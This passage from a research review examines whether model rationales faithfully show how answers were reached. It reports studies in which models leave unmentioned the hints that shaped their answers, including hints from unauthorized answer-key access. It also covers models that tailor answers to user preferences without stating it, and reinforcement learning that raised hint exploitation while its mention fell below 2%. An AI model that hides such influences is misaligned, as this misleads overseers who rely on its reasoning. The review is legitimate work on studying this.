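| Relevant but insufficient rationale | The rationale without "[Fred]" | Filling in missing evidence |
| Rival answer | The answer "Peter", with and without "[Fred]" in the rationale | Judging the topic or the answer instead of the support |
| Answer masked | A closing "So the answer is Fred" removed | Treating a restated answer as a reason |
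| Raters blind to the answer | Raters read the question and rationale, then name the son | Reading the known answer into the rationale |
| Results split by question-only accuracy | Separate results for people who can and cannot name him unaided | Hiding guesses in an average |

The insufficient rationale is the most important control, because it resembles real failures more closely than a shuffled rationale does. If judges accept 80% of complete rationales and 60% of the same rationales with the crucial detail removed, that detail raises acceptance by only 20 percentage points.

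Testing the rival answer is useful with both the complete and the incomplete rationale. A judge who accepts "Peter" when the text names Fred has responded to the topic without checking the name.

Masking needs more care than the table shows. The note "[Fred]" is evidence, so removing every mention of the name would make a good rationale fail. An evaluator can remove only the closing statement or use placeholders, as McKenna and colleagues did, writing "Person A" for "Fred" in both the rationale and the answer. The evaluator should then check that entailment models still accept clearly sufficient rationales.

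Raters may already know an answer that is hidden from them, so these results are most informative for raters who could not answer from the question alone. Asking each rater the question first identifies those people, but may also make raters defend their first answer. A separate group answering only the question can provide a baseline without that risk, though its average will not show what any particular rater knew. Entailment models need their own baseline, because the questions they can answer without a rationale may differ from those the raters can.

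No rater should see two versions of the same item, since the complete rationale would reveal what the incomplete one lacks. Hase and colleagues followed this rule when they acted as observers. The rule requires a larger study. With 100 independent judgements of each version and acceptance rates near 50%, a difference of 10 points could easily arise by chance. Detecting a difference of 5 points reliably would take well over 800 judgements of each version, and splitting the results by question-only accuracy would require that many in each group.

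## Does a rationale that supports the answer show how the answer was reached?

A rationale that supports the answer does not by itself show how the answer was reached. Readers can judge support by comparing the two texts, but faithfulness depends on whether the rationale matches the process that produced the answer, which they cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful therefore also applies to a supporting one. A strict entailment model may avoid some mistakes that human readers make, but it has no access to the process either.

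The question about Fran's son can illustrate all four combinations of support and faithfulness.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Supports "Fred" | The model writes "Fran is the mother of Scrooge's nephew, and his nephew is Fred." It found the answer by combining these two facts. | The model writes the same sentence, but it remembered the answer from its training data and would have given it whatever it wrote. |
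| Does not support "Fred" | The model writes "Fred is the first man named in the passage", and it chose him for that reason. | The model writes "Fran is the mother of Scrooge's nephew", but it chose Fred because he is the first man named in the passage. |

The two rationales in the top row are identical, so an entailment model must give them the same score. A better entailment model or a larger panel of raters could not tell the two cases apart either. An evaluator has to look inside the model that gave the answer, or change something and see whether the answer changes.

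This argument shows only that neither property guarantees the other. In practice they may often occur together, because a model that works through a problem tends to write steps that lead to its answer. But models can write good rationales for answers they should not have given. In PRIMEAPE, for instance, model judges' rationales expressed wrong verdicts about as clearly as correct ones.

### Adding cues and altering the reasoning

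Two studies from 2023 introduced the main ways of testing faithfulness by intervention. In one of them, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. The cues changed the models' answers on several reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe such chains as interpreting the evidence selectively to reach a seemingly predetermined conclusion. Such a chain may support its answer quite well, which would put it in the top right cell of the table.

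Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning instead of the question. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased the text or replaced it with meaningless filler, and checked whether the model's answer changed. If an answer depends on the reasoning, it should stay the same after a paraphrase but change after the other edits. Reviewing this work in *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) notes that the degree of dependence varied substantially from task to task, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

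Adding a cue to the prompt tests whether the rationale leaves out something that affected the answer, while altering the rationale tests whether the answer depends on it. A professor's opinion in the prompt might lead a model to write a one-sided argument, which then determines its answer. Altering the argument would change the answer, but the argument still doesn't mention the professor. Conversely, a model might settle on Fred because he is the first man named, then say so in its rationale. That rationale is faithful even though deleting it would not change the answer.

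### Rates for reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

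Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each type of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Young then used two classifiers to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that matched certain keywords, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and used a panel of three language models to classify the rest.

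| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

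The overall rates were 69.7% and 82.6%, but the two classifiers' results differed much more for the professor. A chain that mentions the professor and then justifies the answer on other grounds would pass the keyword test and probably fail Claude's. Whether such a chain is faithful depends on whether a rationale only has to mention an influence or must also describe its role. The choice of classifier also affects rankings. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models according to the keywords and panel (98.9%) but seventh according to Claude (68.3%).

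Young found a hint-acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, as judged by Claude, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. The difference is poor evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for acknowledgment differed and the hosted model may have changed.

Some of the hints that models left out of their reasoning may not have influenced their answers. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list, without adding any text, made models switch to it in 186 cases. A few of the 650 switches after the claim about an earlier answer could therefore have happened by chance, and in those cases reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate.

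The rates also depend on which text counts as the rationale. Reasoning models write a long chain and then a shorter final response, which may be all that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains acknowledged the hint on average, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the acknowledgment appeared only in the chain in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and in neither text in 11.8%. Measuring support in final responses may therefore mean using the text that leaves out more.

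In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested a subtler kind of cue in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One of their scenarios is a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns the user's political leaning either from the user's message or from material a tool returns. It either gets a plain summary of the leaning or has to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it, excluding reasoning that only mentioned the preference.

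All 15 open-weight models stated such a decision less often when the preference came from a tool or when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A system prompt that asked models to attribute information to its source narrowed that gap for only seven models.

Gema and colleagues point out that their rate does not measure whether the reasoning caused the answer. It is also unclear how often the supplied preference caused it. Depending on the condition, 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference. Because the preferences come in opposite pairs, a model that took a side regardless of the preference would match it about half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without a supplied preference, but some matches could still be accidental.

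### Can experts recognise an unfaithful chain?

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Four models had written the chains in answer to questions on logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. By the paper's counts, the experts judged 23% of the chains with correct answers to be unfaithful (185 of 790), and 52% of those with wrong answers (204 of 393).

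The experts could not see the process, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common was a skipped step, at about 24%, followed by selective explanation, at about 20%. But a skipped step means that the chain fails to support the answer, not that it is unfaithful. The model may have skipped the same step itself, in which case the chain is accurate, and even a complete chain may be made up. Because the labels measure support as well as faithfulness, they cannot be used to tell how closely the two are related. Agreement between the experts was very high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, but they reached it after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not resolve.

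*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting these labels and those of a second benchmark. In tests with Qwen3, a language model that judged the visible text had an average balanced accuracy of about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used internal activity reached 75%. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples, so access to internal activity may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a model judge can detect unfaithfulness by reading the text.

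### When the model already has an answer

An entailment model can help to study the process if researchers also measure what the model believed before it began to reason. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with three small open-weight models. They separated two stages, writing a rationale from the question and then choosing an answer from the question and rationale together. The initial belief was the set of probabilities that the model gave to the options with no rationale. Its strength depended on the normalized entropy:

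entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

where n is the number of options and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The entropy is 0 if the model puts everything on one option and 1 if it has no preference. A model that gives one of five options a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.29, which is a fairly strong belief.

An entailment classifier then scored each sentence of the rationale against several hypotheses. The average score for a hypothesis of the form "the answer is …" measured how explicitly the rationale concluded in favour of the answer. Scores for other hypotheses measured how much the rationale explained that answer and how much it discussed or rejected the alternatives.

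When Mistral-7B had a strong belief about a commonsense question, it wrote a shorter rationale that concentrated on one answer, more often its initial one, and gave fewer reasons against the others. These rationales were more often sufficient by the paper's test, which checks whether the model picks the same answer when given the rationale without the question. A rationale could also pass this test by merely naming the answer. In the second stage, the rationale's sufficiency and explicitness were more weakly related to the model's answer when the belief was strong, so the quality of these rationales seemed to matter less even though they passed the test more often.

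Wan and colleagues also gave each of two models the other's rationales. They used questions where a rationale was sufficient but supported a different answer from the one the reading model initially preferred. The table shows how often that model then chose the answer the rationale supported.

| Questions | Model that read the rationale | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
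| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

This is better evidence of an effect of belief than the correlations are, because a confident model whose rationale agrees with its first answer may have been right the first time. Deciding which answer a rationale supported was also difficult. Four stronger language models voted on it, but they saw the question and may sometimes have guessed.

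### Why guessable questions reveal the least

A supporting rationale is evidence that the model relied on its written steps only if the model would have been less likely to write one otherwise. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model relied on the steps or had settled on its answer beforehand. On a guessable question, the model might write a supporting rationale 85% of the time if it relied on the steps and 80% if it did not, because it knows the answer and can easily find reasons for it. Such a rationale raises the probability of reliance from 50% to only 52%. On a long calculation, a model that had merely guessed might manage supporting steps 20% of the time. The same kind of rationale then raises the probability to 81%. (All these figures are invented.)

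Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a difference of this kind in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. For comparison, another language model read the partial text and named an answer only if the text had indicated one.

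On academic questions that mostly require recall, the probes and the interrupted answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could name an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probes and the reader improved as the reasoning went on, where 0 means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a gap remained on the harder questions. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the text on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy.

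The same question can require reasoning from one model and not from another. On the recall questions, the probe for the smallest DeepSeek model (1.5 billion parameters) started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A support rate may therefore be better evidence of how a weak model reached its answer than of how a strong one did.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in an answer but does not reveal it. That word is a little strong, since the model may still be checking a likely answer, and text that has not yet named an answer is not false. They also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts in belief, so those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

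Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, intervened more directly on early decisions. They could predict from a reasoning model's internal activity whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the task. The model then often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

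### Making the answer depend on the rationale

Researchers can also try to build the connection between rationale and answer into the model. Eisenstein and colleagues had a student model answer from its rationale alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked with questions that come without a passage and instead used training to build the connection in *SCOTT*.

Their premise was that rationales make poor training material if they do not support the answers. When GPT-3 explained the correct answers to 100 yes/no questions, 42% of its explanations added nothing new and another 37% did not justify the answer. A student model trained on human-written rationales instead answered 75.7% of commonsense questions correctly, but its answers barely depended on the rationales it generated. Replacing half of the words in them at random lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points.

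To prevent this, a larger teacher model also wrote rationales for wrong answers, and the student learned to give whichever answer the rationale led to. If the rationale states that the European wildcat does not prey on the black-tailed jackrabbit, the student should answer that the jackrabbit does not fear it, and if the rationale states the opposite, the student should answer that it does. The student therefore can't succeed by ignoring the rationale. After this training, scrambling the rationales lowered accuracy on the commonsense questions by 54 to 61 points, compared with 12 to 28 points for students trained by the same teachers without the wrong-answer examples. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 75%.

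This is good evidence that the answers came to depend on the text, though random words are a crude test. It doesn't show why the student wrote that text. A student could still favour an answer from the start, write a rationale to suit it, and then base its answer on that rationale. Eisenstein and colleagues' student has the same limitation, because it has access to the whole passage when it selects its rationale.

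Counterfactual simulation training, the method of Hase and Potts, instead rewards rationales that help an observer predict what the model would do in a different case. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the same question without the cue.
2. A second language model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
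3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction is right.
4. The model trains towards the successful reasoning and away from the reasoning that failed.

On a set of entailment problems, the observer initially detected the cue's influence in 12% of the cases where the cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected the influence in 87% of such cases, with false alarms below 3%. The training discourages the model from concealing that it follows cues, but not from following them.

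In one example, the question is whether it was morally unacceptable for a person to eat the last donut after their husband had said he was saving it, and the user suggests that it was not. Before training for faithfulness, the model mentioned the user's view in passing, reasoned that the act was rude but minor, and answered "no". After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, said it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and again answered "no". The first rationale supports the answer but does not show that the user's opinion decided it, while the second shows this but otherwise supports the opposite answer. If the statement about matching the user's opinion is removed, an entailment model should classify the second rationale as not supporting "no", so training for faithfulness can lower a support rate.

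The method worked less well beyond cues of this kind. When the observer had to predict answers to related questions, such as one with "most" changed to "least", its accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. The method also helped less with cues that argued against an option. Scores for these cues, which combine detection with avoiding false alarms, rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The model may have learned to report one kind of influence without becoming much better at describing its reasoning in general.

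### Could training for support raise only the score?

A model rewarded for entailment can change its answer to fit its reasoning, or change its reasoning to fit an answer it has already chosen. Both raise the support rate, but only the first makes the answer depend more on the reasoning. Answer leakage would also earn the reward.

*SCOTT* offers a partial test, because its teachers differed in how well their rationales supported the answers. Two of them used a method that favours words that become more likely when the teacher is given the answer. Raters scored how well the rationales justified the answers to a set of yes/no questions. The table compares those scores with the effect of scrambling the students' rationales on two other datasets.

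| Teacher's method | Raters' score for support | Loss on commonsense questions | Loss on fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.48 | 12.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Contrast with no answer | 0.58 | 28.0 points | 6.4 points |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.63 | 21.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Contrast with a wrong answer, plus training on wrong-answer rationales | 0.63 | 61.0 points | 17.4 points |

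Better support seems to have made the students rely somewhat more on their rationales, but not consistently. Teaching the students to follow their rationales had a much larger effect, although it did not change the teacher's rationales for correct answers.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to score well on one measure of faithfulness at a time. Training on one of the four tests that alter the chain of thought improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. When several scores rose together, it was usually because the reasoning and the final answer agreed better. Training a model to write rationales that support its answers might therefore also raise some standard faithfulness scores. But those scores measure how far the answer depends on the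 text, so they could rise even if the rationale still left out a cue that had shaped the answer.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure support and dependence separately within the same chain. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that justify it, then estimate how much the model's prediction of that step depends on those and on the rest:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps / total dependence on earlier steps

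If a line of a proof follows from line 2 alone, but a quarter of the model's dependence is on line 1, the derived line's unfaithfulness is 0.25. A valid proof can therefore be unfaithful. In the experiments, greater unfaithfulness at the answer went with greater uncertainty, but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

This measure is least useful when the answer can be guessed from the question alone. It counts only dependence on earlier steps beyond what the question already determines, so in these cases the total for the answer is close to zero and the ratio means very little, even though the model may have ignored everything it wrote.

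None of these studies trained models using an entailment model's score as the reward and then tested faithfulness. An experiment could do this by testing the models with added cues before and after training, and reporting results for guessable questions separately. If the support rate rose but the rationales still left out the cues, training would have improved the rationales as arguments but not as records of how the models reached their answers.
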